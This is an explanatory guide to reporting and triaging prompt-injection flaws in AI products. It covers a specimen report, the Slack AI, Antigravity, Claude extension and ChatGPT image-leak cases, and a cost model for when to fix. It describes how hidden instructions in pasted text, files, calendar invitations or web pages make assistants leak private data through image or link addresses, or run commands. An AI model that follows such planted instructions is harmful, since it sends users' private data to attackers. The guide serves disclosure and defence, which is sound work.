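If several apps share a flaw because they use the same faulty component, the reporter should contact the component's maker first, because it can write one fix for the other vendors to install. If several vendors have made the same design mistake independently, each needs its own fix. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* describes an extreme example in which more than 23,000 Android apps were vulnerable to interception of their secure connections, and CERT/CC had to coordinate with thousands of vendors.

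The image leak belongs with the design mistakes, as do many newer attacks. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* describes how Zenity Labs showed at the 2026 Black Hat security conference that an email, a calendar invitation or a link could make AI browsers from Anthropic, Google, Perplexity, OpenAI and Microsoft act against their users. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury told reporters, "This is not a bug we can patch away". Even so, the consequences differed between products. According to CTech, OpenAI's browser could be made to send phishing messages through the victim's WhatsApp account, while attacks on three of the others could reach developer tools on the victim's computer.

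For this reason, a reporter should test each product separately and send each vendor its own report. The reports can describe the mechanism in the same words, but the settings, success rate and data reached will differ. The reporter should tell each vendor that others are affected, and ideally notify them all on the same day, because one vendor's fix can alert attackers to the flaw in the others' products. Reporters should read the terms of any bug bounty first. CERT/CC's *Request Guidelines* advises them to consider the legal effect of a non-disclosure agreement before reporting, and agreeing to one vendor's terms of silence could prevent them from warning the rest.

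CERT/CC usually recommends trying the vendor first. Its *Reporter Vulnerability Response Process* suggests using a coordinator when a case involves many vendors, when a flaw could cause damage on a national scale, or when the reporter wants to stay anonymous. A coordinator can also step in when a vendor stops responding or fixes a critical flaw without documenting it. For a leak in one app whose vendor answers its email, a coordinator would probably just add another person to every exchange.

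Reports sent to CERT/CC through FLARE-AI go into its existing case system. Its staff review them and, where warranted, contact other affected vendors and issue CVE identifiers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Individual reporters can't easily alert those vendors themselves, since they may have tested only one product and not know who else is affected.

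### A specimen report

The report below describes the flaw in Quillfern Chat. The reporter would attach the test text privately.

> **Quillfern Chat can send a user's conversation to an outside server through an image**  
> Summary: Quillfern's website loads images from any address the model writes. If a user pastes text containing a hidden instruction, the model may put part of the conversation into an image address. The owner of the image server can then read it.  
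> Product and access: Quillfern Chat website, free plan, Firefox on Windows, from Ireland. Tested 2–4 November 2026.  
> Models: Quillfern Standard (the default) and Quillfern Deep. The site does not show version numbers.  
> Settings: Memory off, everything else at default.  
> Input channel: Pasted text.  
> Data reached: The current conversation. I did not test saved memories or past conversations.  
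> Output route: Automatic image loading.  
> User actions: The victim copies text from the attacker's page, pastes it into Quillfern and presses send. The data leaves without a further click.  
> How often it works: When I openly asked for an image from my server, with no hidden instruction, the site loaded it in 20 of 20 attempts. The full attack worked in 6 of 20 attempts on Standard (95% range 15% to 52%) and 1 of 20 on Deep (1% to 24%). I used the same text and a new conversation each time. Please try the full attack on Standard at least ten times.  
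> Evidence: I used only my own account and server. The stolen "secret" was a booking reference I had made up. I attach the server log, a screen recording and the identifiers of all 60 conversations.  
> What would make this more serious: The victim has to paste in the attacker's text, so I would understand a low rating. If you add file uploads, an attacker would only need to send someone a document and have them ask Quillfern to summarise it. With web browsing, the instruction could be on any page a user asks about. Links that fill in the question box could reduce the attack to one click. Email would be the most serious addition, because anyone can write to your users as often as they like, and the mailbox would hold more private data to steal. I don't know whether you plan any of these, but the image loading would work the same way with all of them. Please repeat this test before you launch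 one.  
> Possible fix: You could stop loading images from addresses you do not control. I have not checked what else this would affect.  
> Who else knows: Nobody. I have not tested other companies' apps, and I know of no public discussion or real attacks.  
> Publication: I would like to publish an account after the fix and am happy to agree on a date.

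## Judging whether a report describes a flaw or intended behaviour

When the report on Quillfern Chat arrives, the company's security team has to decide what it describes. Every part of the app works as its developers intended, so one reviewer could truthfully close the report as intended behaviour, while another could just as truthfully call it a leak of private conversations. They are less likely to talk past each other if both work through the same questions in the same order:

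1. Can we reproduce it?
2. Does it cross a boundary the user relies on?
3. Who has to do what for it to work?
4. Would any of these answers change with a planned feature?

### Working through the questions

To reproduce a flaw, the team repeats the reporter's test on the current version of the app, as many times as the report suggests. Microsoft, which revised its bounty rules for the consumer Copilot again on 20 October 2026, accepts only flaws that work on the latest version and asks reporters for the conversation ID. The team must also check that the effect is real, because a model can write convincing output for a command that never ran. Microsoft excludes cases of such simulated code execution.

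Not every prompt injection is a security flaw. In *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), Microsoft wrote that getting text into someone's prompt is not a vulnerability in itself. The text had to change the model's behaviour substantially, such as by making it do a completely different task. Adding irrelevant information did not count. Microsoft later based the test on consequences instead. An injection is a security flaw if the attacker can take another user's data or act with that user's permissions. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft calls it a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately. The later test is easier to apply because a reviewer can check whether data left the app but has to guess what "substantially" means.

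The later test also leaves out deception, even when users depend on the answer. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by the researcher vict0ni, describes calendar invitations containing characters that Gemini can read but people can't see. These could make the assistant give the user a false organiser, description or meeting link, even if the user never accepted the invitation. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reported on 8 October that Google had declined to act. Google argued that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that it tricks the person rather than the system, and that a change would not make users less prone to such tricks. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* adds that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the same technique. Google could therefore probably have blocked it,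 although people could still have sent misleading invitations in plain text. The attack doesn't send private data out of the app, but users who ask an assistant who sent an invitation rely on the answer.

The third question covers both the attacker and the victim. The attacker may need an account, a place in the same organisation or only an email address. The victim may have to do something careless or just use the app normally. If the attacker and the victim are the same person, there is usually no flaw. Microsoft excludes injections that affect only the person who makes them, and Google left jailbreaks out of its AI bounty, noting that they typically affect only the user's own session.

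The exclusion for attacks on oneself can mislead a hurried reviewer, because careful reporters test only on their own accounts and so appear to be attacking themselves. The reviewer should ask who could supply the text in real use, regardless of who supplied it in the test.

Reporters can rarely answer the question about planned features, and the security team may not know either, so someone has to ask the people building the product and write their answer on the report. A vendor can work through all four questions and still leave the behaviour unchanged, as OpenAI did when it marked the ChatGPT image leak "won't fix" in 2023.

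### Slack AI, August 2024

Slack is a workplace messaging product, and each organisation has its own workspace. Any member of the workspace can search its public channels, but only invited people can read private ones. Slack AI answers questions by searching the public channels and any private channels the person asking belongs to.

PromptArmor, a firm that monitors AI products for corporate customers, found that an attacker could use this search to steal data from the person asking. Its *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a developer who keeps an API key, a password for software, in a private channel. An attacker in the same workspace creates a public channel with no other members and posts an instruction there. When the developer asks Slack AI for the key, the search retrieves both the key and the instruction. Slack AI then replies with a false error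 message and a link to log in again, with the key written into the link's address. If the developer clicks the link, the key goes to the attacker's server.

The attack works even if the attacker doesn't know the key or have access to the private channel, and even if the developer never joined the attacker's channel. In PromptArmor's example, Slack AI cited only the developer's private channel as its source, so the developer had little chance of tracing the attack. In a second demonstration, Slack AI's summary of a manager's messages included an ordinary phishing link.

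The exchange between the two companies took less than a week:

- **Wednesday 14 August.** PromptArmor reported the flaw. On the same day, Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files and connected drives, such as Google Drive, as well as messages.
- **Thursday 15 August.** Slack asked for more information. PromptArmor sent more videos and screenshots. It also told Slack that it intended to publish, because of the severity of the flaw and the previous day's change.
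- **Friday 16 August.** Slack asked another question and PromptArmor answered it.
- **Monday 19 August.** Slack replied that it had reviewed the report and found the evidence insufficient. It said the information in the first video came from a public channel, which every member of the workspace can search, and added, "This is intended behavior."
- **Tuesday 20 August.** PromptArmor published its account. Slack deployed a patch the same day.
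- **Wednesday 21 August.** Slack published a short statement.

In that statement, Slack (2024) said the attack worked only "under very limited and specific circumstances". The attacker needed an existing account in the same workspace and could then "phish users for certain data". It said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data without authorisation. A spokesperson gave a similar account in ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*, and described the attack as tricking a colleague with a phishing link.

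The victim had to ask a question that matched the attacker's message and then click the link, so PromptArmor overstated the flaw when it wrote that attackers could "steal anything" in a private channel. But calling the attack phishing leaves out that Slack AI fetched a secret the attacker didn't know and put it in the link, which an ordinary phisher can't do.

On 19 August, Slack addressed whether Slack AI was allowed to show this user a message from a public channel, which it was. PromptArmor was asking whether a private message could end up on an outsider's server. Slack's reviewer looked at the data going into the model, while PromptArmor looked at the data coming out. Slack's statement two days later covered who would have to do what for the attack to work.

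Willison (2024) concluded in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* that Slack did not yet understand the nature or severity of the problem. The reviewer may also have misread the video. Slack's reply relied on a citation of a public channel, but PromptArmor found that the answer containing the key cited only the private channel, while the phishing answer cited the attacker's public one. A reviewer who saw a public citation could easily have assumed that the secret was public too. Writing down where the data started and where it ended would have prevented that mistake. PromptArmor praised Slack's security team for responding promptly and trying to understand the issue.

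PromptArmor also suggested that an attacker might not need an account if Slack AI followed instructions in files. A user could download a PDF and upload it to Slack without noticing an instruction in white text. PromptArmor thought this "highly likely" to work but had not tried it, because it finished testing before 14 August. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* says the magazine asked Slack's owner, Salesforce, about files and received no response to that question. It is therefore not publicly known whether the file attack worked in the six days before the patch. Slack was in the best position to find out, because it had the new file feature, the open report and the reporter's demonstration on the same day.

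### Whether prompt injection is a vulnerability at all

Michael Bargury, the Zenity co-founder who said nobody could patch away the AI browser attacks, objects to treating successful prompt injections as vulnerabilities. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, an April 2025 post on his blog, mbgsec, he argues that a vendor can block one hostile prompt, but researchers will find another, often on the same day. He says that calling the problem fixed therefore gives customers a false sense of security.

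Bargury regards the risk as a design choice. An attacker who takes control of an AI agent can use it to do anything it could do for its user, so each vendor trades power against safety. Customers can't judge that trade unless they see what goes wrong, so he calls individual injections "demonstrations" and wants researchers to share them openly, as they do with malware. Nobody privately reports each new virus to Microsoft or Apple, or calls malware "fixed" because one sample is on a blocklist. He still sees a use for disclosure where a vendor has made a risky choice without realising it, but he thinks the report should be about the agent's architecture rather than a particular prompt.

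Google's experience with jailbreaks, which it left out of its bug bounty partly because it could not easily tell which ones were duplicates, gives this some support. A vendor that counted every hostile wording as a separate flaw would have the same trouble with prompt injection, and its list of flaws would keep growing.

Willison, in *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, agrees that filters can't solve the problem, because an attacker will find the 1% of prompts that get through. He argues for a more practical approach, in which the vendor removes one of the three ingredients of the lethal trifecta. He says the easiest to remove is usually the app's ability to send data out. The vendor then no longer has to recognise the attacker's wording.

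In September 2025, Salesforce closed a route through which its AI agent could leak customer data. The security firm Noma had placed hidden instructions in a form that companies use to collect sales enquiries. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, it put customers' email addresses into an image address. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but one of these had expired and the researchers had registered it. Salesforce corrected its list and stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted domains. Google has closed a similar route in its Gemini assistant. According to Tenable's *The Trifecta*, the security firm found during testing that Gemini no longer displayed images from an attacker's address, so it had to look for another way to get data out.

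Closing a route for leaking data can take several attempts. Microsoft 365 Copilot limited images to approved addresses, but in 2025 the firm Aim Labs found that one of these, a Microsoft Teams address, would forward requests anywhere. The finding still gave Microsoft a specific mistake to correct, which a report containing only another persuasive email would not have done.

Bargury's malware comparison is weaker than it looks, because operating system makers fix the holes that malware uses, and researchers report them privately. His advice to report the architecture is sound, and the Quillfern report already follows it. The sentence "The website loads images from any address the model writes" describes the design and stays true whatever the hidden instruction is. The vendor can also use this approach to count flaws. Fifty prompts that send data out through the same image display are one flaw,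 and a prompt that uses a clickable link instead reveals another.

People still disagree about how often a vendor can close the route without removing something users want. A chat app loses little if it stops loading images from unknown servers. But an AI browser has to visit sites its vendor doesn't know, and any of them could be collecting data, so Bargury's case is much stronger for products like that.

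### "Intended behavior" at Google and Anthropic

Google had closed the image route in Gemini, but in November 2025 it responded differently to a report of the same route in Antigravity, a programming tool that uses Gemini. A researcher known as p1njc70r reported that hidden instructions could make Antigravity send data out through an image. In a post that Willison quotes, the researcher said Google had marked the report as intended behaviour.

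In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* (2025), Rehberger says he had reported the flaw in May 2025 to the makers of Windsurf, an earlier tool whose code Google licensed for Antigravity. After researchers began sending reports, Google published a list of known issues, including data theft and code execution through prompt injection, and said its team was working on fixes. Rehberger thought the fixes would be relatively simple. Google is unlikely to have intended a behaviour that it was working to remove.

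The security firm Mindgard received an even more confusing reply. It had found that a hostile project could include a rules file that made Antigravity overwrite one of its own settings files. The attacker's command then ran every time the user opened Antigravity, even if the user had uninstalled and reinstalled it. According to Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025), the firm reported this on 19 November, the day after the tool's release, and Google closed the report after 48 hours as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". But in the message that came with this decision, Google wrote "we already know about this issue" and explained that it accepts only first reports. That explanation fits a duplicate report, whose flaw a vendor may well intend to fix.

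Mindgard disagreed that its report was a duplicate. Google's entry on code execution asked people to file a report if an attack worked with automatic commands switched off, and Mindgard's attack did. On 25 November, Mindgard noticed that Google had widened its entry on data theft to cover routes besides images. Late that day, after Mindgard had published its account, Google used the reopened ticket to ask about a setting, then filed a bug with the product team.

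Google had some reason to treat Antigravity differently from a chat app. Programmers install it to run commands and change files, and it warns them about data theft when they first open it. Vendors of similar tools also rely on users to mark a project as trusted before the AI works on it. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* records a 2025 report that the vendor rejected on those grounds. But Mindgard points out that Antigravity's AI features don't work in an untrusted project. Users therefore have to click "trust" to use the product, so the click is weak evidence that they made a decision about security.

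Approval prompts have a similar weakness. In June 2026, Odson and Morris got Antigravity to send a planted key out through an image after it read a hostile web page (*Faking the Pipeline*, 2026). Antigravity first asked the user to approve a "visual debug token", but the prompt mentioned neither the key nor the outside server, so the user had no way of knowing what they were agreeing to.

Google accepted a report from Pillar Security about an attack that bypassed Antigravity's Secure Mode, patched the flaw on 28 February 2026 and paid a reward, according to CyberScoop. A reporter can show that something is a flaw much more easily if the vendor has already named the security boundary it crosses. If a product has a setting that should stop the attack, the reporter should switch it on, repeat the test and put the result near the top of the report.

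Vendors can also miss information when their verdicts are unclear. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes stealing passwords through the tool's built-in browser and mentions three other data leaks that don't need the browser. PromptArmor did not report its research privately because Google had already indicated that it knew about the risk. If Google had said which leaks it knew about and which it was fixing, PromptArmor could have checked whether its findings were new.

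Anthropic gave fuller reasons when it declined to fix a flaw involving Claude Desktop Extensions in early 2026. These add-ons let Claude's desktop app use other programs on the computer. *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, by the browser security firm LayerX, describes a calendar event containing instructions to download and run code. When the user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", Claude passed the instructions to an extension that can run commands. LayerX rated the flaw 10 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale.

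Anthropic said the attack "falls outside our current threat model" because users choose which extensions to install and what permissions to give them. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* also reports a spokesperson's statement that the victim must have allowed the tools to run without asking. LayerX's term "zero-click" is accurate for the attack itself but leaves out these earlier choices. By Anthropic's account, many of the 10,000 users in LayerX's headline may not have been exposed.

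LayerX has the better argument about the boundary, because a user who lets Claude read a calendar and run programs has not agreed to let anyone who sends an invitation run programs too. Anthropic at least explained its reasoning, so LayerX knows which assumption to challenge. Giving reasons also makes errors easier to catch, such as when Anthropic mistakenly closed a report about Claude's Files API.

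### Five reports before and after file uploads

Suppose Quillfern plans to let users upload documents, and its security team has five open reports. The team rates a flaw High if a stranger can get private data while the victim uses the app normally, Medium if the victim also has to click something, and Low if the victim has to do something unusual, such as pasting in text from an attacker's page. A separate content team handles complaints about what the model writes.

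The last column assumes Quillfern changes nothing else. The ratings in that column are predictions, like PromptArmor's view of files in Slack, until someone runs the tests with a real upload. The rating for the report about the vendor's instructions to the model follows Microsoft, which treats extracting such instructions as out of scope.

| Report | Does it cross a boundary? | What must the victim do? | Rating today | Rating after file uploads launch |
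|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction sends the conversation out through an image. It worked in 6 of 20 attempts. | Yes. A stranger receives a private conversation. | Paste in the attacker's text and press send. | Low | High. The victim only has to upload a stranger's document and ask about it. |
| A hidden instruction puts the conversation into the address of a link. | Yes, if the victim clicks. | Paste in the attacker's text, press send and click the link. | Low | Medium. Uploading a document replaces the pasting, but the victim still has to click. |
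| A hidden instruction makes a summary praise a product. | No data leaves, but the summary misleads the user. | Paste in the attacker's text and ask for a summary. | Content issue | Content issue, but more urgent, because people will ask for summaries of documents they have not read. |
| A user persuades the model to reveal Quillfern's standing instructions to it. | No. The user sees no other person's data. | Nothing. There is no victim. | Intended behaviour | Intended behaviour |
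| A reply contained what looked like a stranger's home address. Nobody has reproduced it. | Unknown until Quillfern checks its own records. | Nothing, as far as anyone knows. | Unrated, and still open. High if the records confirm it. | The same, but Quillfern should settle it before launch, because uploaded files would give the app more private data to leak. |

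## Deciding whether to fix now, before launch or later

Quillfern's security team has rated the image leak Low for now and expects it to become High once users can upload files. The team still has to decide whether to fix it now, just before uploads launch, or after the launch. OpenAI faced this choice with the same flaw in April 2023, before it launched plugins.

### ChatGPT's image leak from 2023 to 2025

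Rehberger reported the leak to OpenAI on 9 April 2023 and pointed out that plugins would let attackers exploit it remotely. According to *ChatGPT Plugins*, OpenAI replied after some discussion that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no changes. The flaw was public by 14 April, when Willison linked to Samoilenko's description of it.

Over the next eight months OpenAI kept adding features while the leak stayed open. Each gave an attacker something new:

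- Browsing, along with plugins that read web pages, PDFs or video transcripts, let a stranger supply the instruction. Hidden text could also trigger other plugins that the user had not asked for, as Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* reported. On 19 May, forty days after Rehberger's report, Willison (2023) described a demonstration in which a web page got ChatGPT to fetch the user's latest email from Gmail and send it out.
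- File uploads, which came with a tool called Code Interpreter for running code on them, put the user's documents within reach. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT's New Code Interpreter Has Giant Security Hole* noted that the victim still had to paste in the address of a hostile page, and often had to click a link as well.
- Custom instructions, which ChatGPT adds to every exchange, let an attack continue indefinitely. Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* showed that a hostile line there could send out a summary of each new message and reply. Rehberger compared this to an intruder setting up a forwarding rule in someone's email.
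- Plugins that create documents or videos let an attacker take much more data at once. An image address is an awkward way to send a long text. In Embrace the Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, the hidden instruction has a plugin save the whole conversation as a file on another site, and the image leaks only the link to that file. Rehberger sent OpenAI a draft on 23 September and got an automated reply.
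- Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users build and share, let an attacker write the chatbot's instructions directly. SecurityWeek described one that Rehberger built and named "The Thief". It offered a game of tic-tac-toe, asked for the player's email address and password, and sent them to his server.

Closing the image route in April would have blocked only some of these attacks. In the email demonstration, the plugin that had read the hostile page sent the data out through a second request. The custom instructions and saved-file attacks did need the image. When a vendor estimates what a fix is worth, it can count only the losses that would have occurred through the route the fix closes.

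OpenAI began checking image addresses around 21 December. By then, Microsoft had already closed the equivalent leak in Bing Chat, which took ten weeks according to Embrace The Red, and Anthropic had closed Claude's in two weeks. Embrace The Red reported in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* that OpenAI's check covered only the web app and still let small amounts of data through.

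In October 2024 Rehberger reported several ways around the check. Some still worked when he returned to the subject in 2025, and a new ChatGPT feature had made them more harmful by giving the model material from the user's recent conversations, along with saved memories, at the start of each new chat. Embrace the Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* demonstrates how a hostile PDF or web page could send that material out through an image. The attack might have exposed a user's current conversation in 2023, but by 2025 it could expose earlier ones too. Rehberger asked OpenAI about the fix several times over a month and received no update, so he published without the exact wording of the attack, though he saw signs that OpenAI was still changing the check.

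Almost all of this history comes from Rehberger, with little from OpenAI. SecurityWeek asked the company for comment in December 2023, but its article includes no reply. The published attacks are demonstrations, not thefts by criminals, but this is only weak reassurance because a victim of the image leak sees a normal answer and has nothing to report.

OpenAI's reply in April was a defensible rating of ChatGPT as it stood that day. Its weakness is that Rehberger had named the feature that would change the rating, yet OpenAI decided against a fix and, as far as outsiders can tell, set no date to reconsider.

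### Whether an early fix would have been cheap

In his post on custom instructions, Rehberger says that a fix in April would have been "pretty straight forward and cheap engineering wise", and that waiting was making the fix harder because more and more plugins relied on ChatGPT to display their images.

He judged how much work a fix would have taken in April without seeing OpenAI's code or knowing what else its engineers had to do. The quick fixes at Microsoft and Anthropic give his judgment some support, although calendar time is a poor guide to hours of work. Users also lose something if the app stops showing outside images, but probably not much in April 2023, when they used ChatGPT mainly to read and write text.

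The claim about plugins is plausible for at least one kind. A plugin that draws diagrams may keep each picture on its own server and give ChatGPT the address. If ChatGPT then refuses to load images from servers it doesn't know, the diagrams disappear and the plugin's maker complains. Nobody has published a count of the plugins that worked this way. Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* found 445 approved plugins in 2023, but that figure covers the whole store, including many plugins that had no use for pictures.

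OpenAI's eventual choice of fix is consistent with Rehberger's account. It could have blocked every image from an outside domain, but it instead added a check on each address, which Willison (2023) called "a bit weird". OpenAI would have had less reason to do this if a full block wouldn't have broken anything. But it may have just wanted its users to keep seeing images, a reason it would also have had in April.

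So the first claim is likely but unproven, and the second describes a real mechanism whose effect is of unknown size. A vendor in the same position knows far more than Rehberger did, because it can ask its engineers how much work the fix would take today and which planned features would rely on the faulty behaviour by launch day.

### Putting numbers on the choice

A short calculation shows which of these estimates matter most. The figures are invented, and dollar amounts are in thousands.

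Suppose Quillfern plans to launch file uploads in three months (T = 3). Fixing the image leak now would cost $20,000 (c₀ = 20, in thousands), including staff time and whatever users lose. Fixing it after launch would cost $60,000 (c₁ = 60), because other features would rely on outside images by then. While victims have to paste in the hostile text themselves, Quillfern expects to lose $1,000 a month to the leak (r₀ = 1). Once strangers can send documents, it expects to lose $30,000 a month (r₁ = 30). These losses are averages, and in most months nothing happens. For example, a 1% chance each month of a $3 million incident gives an expected loss of $30,000 a month.

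If uploads launch with the leak open, Quillfern expects to need two months to close it (D = 2). Unless someone fixes the leak, there is an 80% chance that uploads will launch with it (q = 0.8). In the remaining 20% of cases, Quillfern cancels the feature or replaces the faulty component for some other reason.

The expected costs are:

- Fix now: c₀ = 20
- Fix just before launch: r₀T + qc₀ = 3 + 0.8 × 20 = 19
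- Fix after launch: r₀T + q(r₁D + c₁) = 3 + 0.8 × (60 + 60) = 99

Fixing the leak after launch costs Quillfern 80 more than fixing it just before. Fixing it immediately instead of just before launch changes the cost by only 1. On these figures, the exact week hardly matters as long as the fix comes before launch.

Waiting until just before launch is slightly better because the fix may prove unnecessary. That possibility saves 4 on average, while three months of small losses total 3. If launch is certain, there is no such saving and waiting costs 23. Launch was probably close to certain for OpenAI in April 2023, since Rehberger was warning about a feature the company already intended to release.

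The advantage of waiting also depends on someone remembering to do the work. If there is a 30% chance that the team forgets and has to fix the leak after launch, the expected cost is 0.7 × 19 + 0.3 × 99 = 43, more than twice the cost of fixing it now. Even a 1.25% chance of forgetting cancels the advantage. Few companies could be that sure of remembering, especially when someone has closed the report as "won't fix" and the product team has never seen it.

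Quillfern should also fix the flaw now if the fix, which costs 20 today, would cost more than 21.25 just before launch. One new feature that displays outside images could easily add that much.

The table shows what happens when one part of the example changes.

| Change to the example | Fix now | Fix just before launch | Fix after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 19 | 99 |
| Launch with the leak is certain unless someone fixes it | 20 | 23 | 123 |
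| Launch is six months away | 20 | 22 | 102 |
| The fix costs 30 by the eve of launch | 20 | 27 | 99 |
| There is a 30% chance of forgetting the fix before launch | 20 | 43 | 99 |
| The leak stays open for seven months after launch | 20 | 19 | 219 |
| A late fix costs the same as an early one | 20 | 19 | 67 |
| Quillfern will probably replace the component before launch (q = 0.1) | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Uploads do not raise the losses, and a late fix costs the same as an early one | 20 | 19 | 21 |

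OpenAI's first check on images came roughly seven months after the email demonstration in May 2023. Two months may therefore be optimistic for a vendor that has already decided the behaviour is a feature.

The formula also covers only one launch, while ChatGPT had several. Suppose Quillfern adds web browsing two months after uploads, losses rise to 50 a month, and Quillfern closes the leak two months later. The expected cost is then 3 + 0.8 × (60 + 100 + 60) = 179. A team that keeps comparing the cost of a fix with the losses expected before the next launch may postpone the fix every time and never add up the total.

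### When waiting is the right choice

The clearest reason to wait is that the flawed component will soon be replaced. Say Quillfern is rewriting the part of its app that displays replies, and the new version won't load outside images. If the rewrite is 90% certain to arrive before uploads do, a separate fix now would be mostly wasted. Even ignoring the leak until after launch would cost 15, while fixing it immediately would cost 20.

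The cheapest plan, at a cost of 5, is still to check just before launch and fix the leak only if the rewrite is late. But rewrites are often late. If the chance of launching with the old component is really 50%, ignoring the leak until after launch costs 63, while checking and fixing it if necessary costs 13. With the other figures unchanged, a vendor can afford to ignore the leak until after launch only if that chance is below about 14%.

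A vendor may also know that a cheaper fix is coming. If Quillfern's software supplier plans to add a setting that blocks outside images, and using it would cost 5, waiting for it lowers the expected cost to 7. The vendor should get a date from the supplier before relying on a planned fix.

More urgent work is also a good reason to delay a fix. Suppose the only engineer who can fix the image leak is busy with another flaw that is already losing 30 a month. Moving that engineer to the image leak for a month adds 30 to the cost of fixing it now. It then makes sense to finish the urgent job first, provided enough time remains to fix the leak before launch.

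Some new features don't affect the flaw. A new colour scheme, for example, doesn't let strangers put text in front of the model, so its launch date is no reason to hurry the fix. The last row of the table describes a case like this, in which all three options cost about the same.

A vendor can also reach that result less respectably, by counting only its own losses from a data leak when most of the harm falls on users. If Quillfern counted a tenth of the losses, fixing the leak after launch would appear to cost 53. If it also believed that a late fix would cost no more than an early one, the figure would be 21, and it would see almost no reason to act before launch. The calculation should include users' losses, even though the vendor will have to guess at the amount.

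### Evidence on the cost of late fixes

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for evidence that errors become far more expensive to correct as a project goes on. They found that nearly every citation led back to one book from 1981 or related work by its author. The book relied on data from large systems of the 1970s. A later paper listed nine supposed studies of the effect, but only the 1981 book contained data from real projects. Textbooks have long taught that the effect exists, in some versions as a hundredfold increase, and many programmers would accept without argument that a late fix costs three times as much as an early one.

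Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers on these projects logged their time in minutes and recorded the stages at which they introduced and removed each error. The researchers divided the time spent on each round of review or testing by the number of errors it removed. This let them compare, for example, design errors caught in a design review with those that survived until the final tests.

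The increases were small. The median time to deal with a design error was 11 minutes in a design review and 14 minutes in acceptance testing, the last stage before delivery. For coding errors, it rose from 10 minutes to 16. Errors in the requirements took 13 minutes in an early review and 33 when the team was combining its code with other people's, but individual times varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. The only significant increase was for planning errors, from 8 minutes to 24 when they lasted until the first tests of the code.

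This is good evidence against a universal law of rising costs, but much weaker evidence about launches, because the data stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the older studies reported steep increases even before delivery, so their own data should have shown such increases. That is a fair answer to the older studies, but costs could still jump on launch day. They also mention a 1995 report from Nortel, a telephone equipment maker, of much higher costs for patching software in the field.

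The projects were also unusual. All of them used a disciplined method that stresses early reviews and was developed at the institute where two of the researchers worked. The median project took about two months. The study did not separate serious errors from trivial ones, and about a quarter of the corrections were to documentation.

A chat app that runs on its vendor's servers should be easier to patch than a telephone exchange, so a late fix may take little work to install. It still takes some, since OpenAI's first check on images protected the website but not the phone apps. In Rehberger's account, the larger problem is that other people's products stop working properly when the vendor removes something they rely on. Counting the minutes spent on errors in unfinished software doesn't measure that disruption.

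Quillfern's decision is the same whether or not late fixes cost more. Fixing the leak now costs 20. Because of the losses between launch and fix, fixing it after launch costs 67 even if a late fix costs the same as an early one, and 51 even if the late fix is free. The finding by Menzies and colleagues matters more for the choice between fixing now and fixing just before launch. If costs do stay flat, a vendor with a dependable reminder can reasonably wait until then.

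### How soon someone else finds the flaw

The monthly losses depend on whether an attacker knows about the leak. A vendor may assume that only the reporter knows, and that it is therefore safe to keep the leak quiet for a few months. Two 2017 studies tried to measure how often different people find the same flaw, and got quite different results.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Nearly all were of high or critical severity. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties reported it, in practice before a fix became public. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws were rediscovered, with rates ranging from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. In Chrome, about two thirds of the second reports that arrived within a year came in the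 first month.

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. In the original, the researchers mistakenly counted some cases in which Google's automatic testing system reported the same Chrome flaw twice. After they checked the records by hand, the rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points. The remaining errors probably make the rates too low, because criminals don't report the flaws they find and some records leave out a second discoverer. OpenSSL's records, for instance, credit only one of the two groups that found Heartbleed, a famous flaw from 2014, within days of each other.

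In the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used a private collection of more than 200 exploits, which are working attacks on flaws that the software's maker may not know about. They measured what share of the underlying flaws other people found and made public. The median share was 0.87% over 90 days and 5.76% over a year. Over the full 14 years, the share was 40%.

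The gap is especially wide at three months: 0.87% in the RAND data, 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android. Much of it probably arises because the samples contain different kinds of flaw. Specialists built the RAND collection for use in real attacks, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such people look for different flaws, with different techniques, from those who report to vendors. Herr and colleagues add that the RAND team had full dates for only about 127 of its cases.

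A leak in a chat app is closer to the flaws in the vendor reports, and may be easier to find than most of them. People can notice that ChatGPT displays images from any address without seeing its source code, and Samoilenko and Rehberger did so independently within days of each other. Less serious flaws may also attract more repeat reports. Herr and colleagues quote figures from the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, where the rate of repeat reports was 16.9% for the most severe category and 28.1% for the next. Many people could still find a flaw that a vendor has rated Low because it does little harm today.

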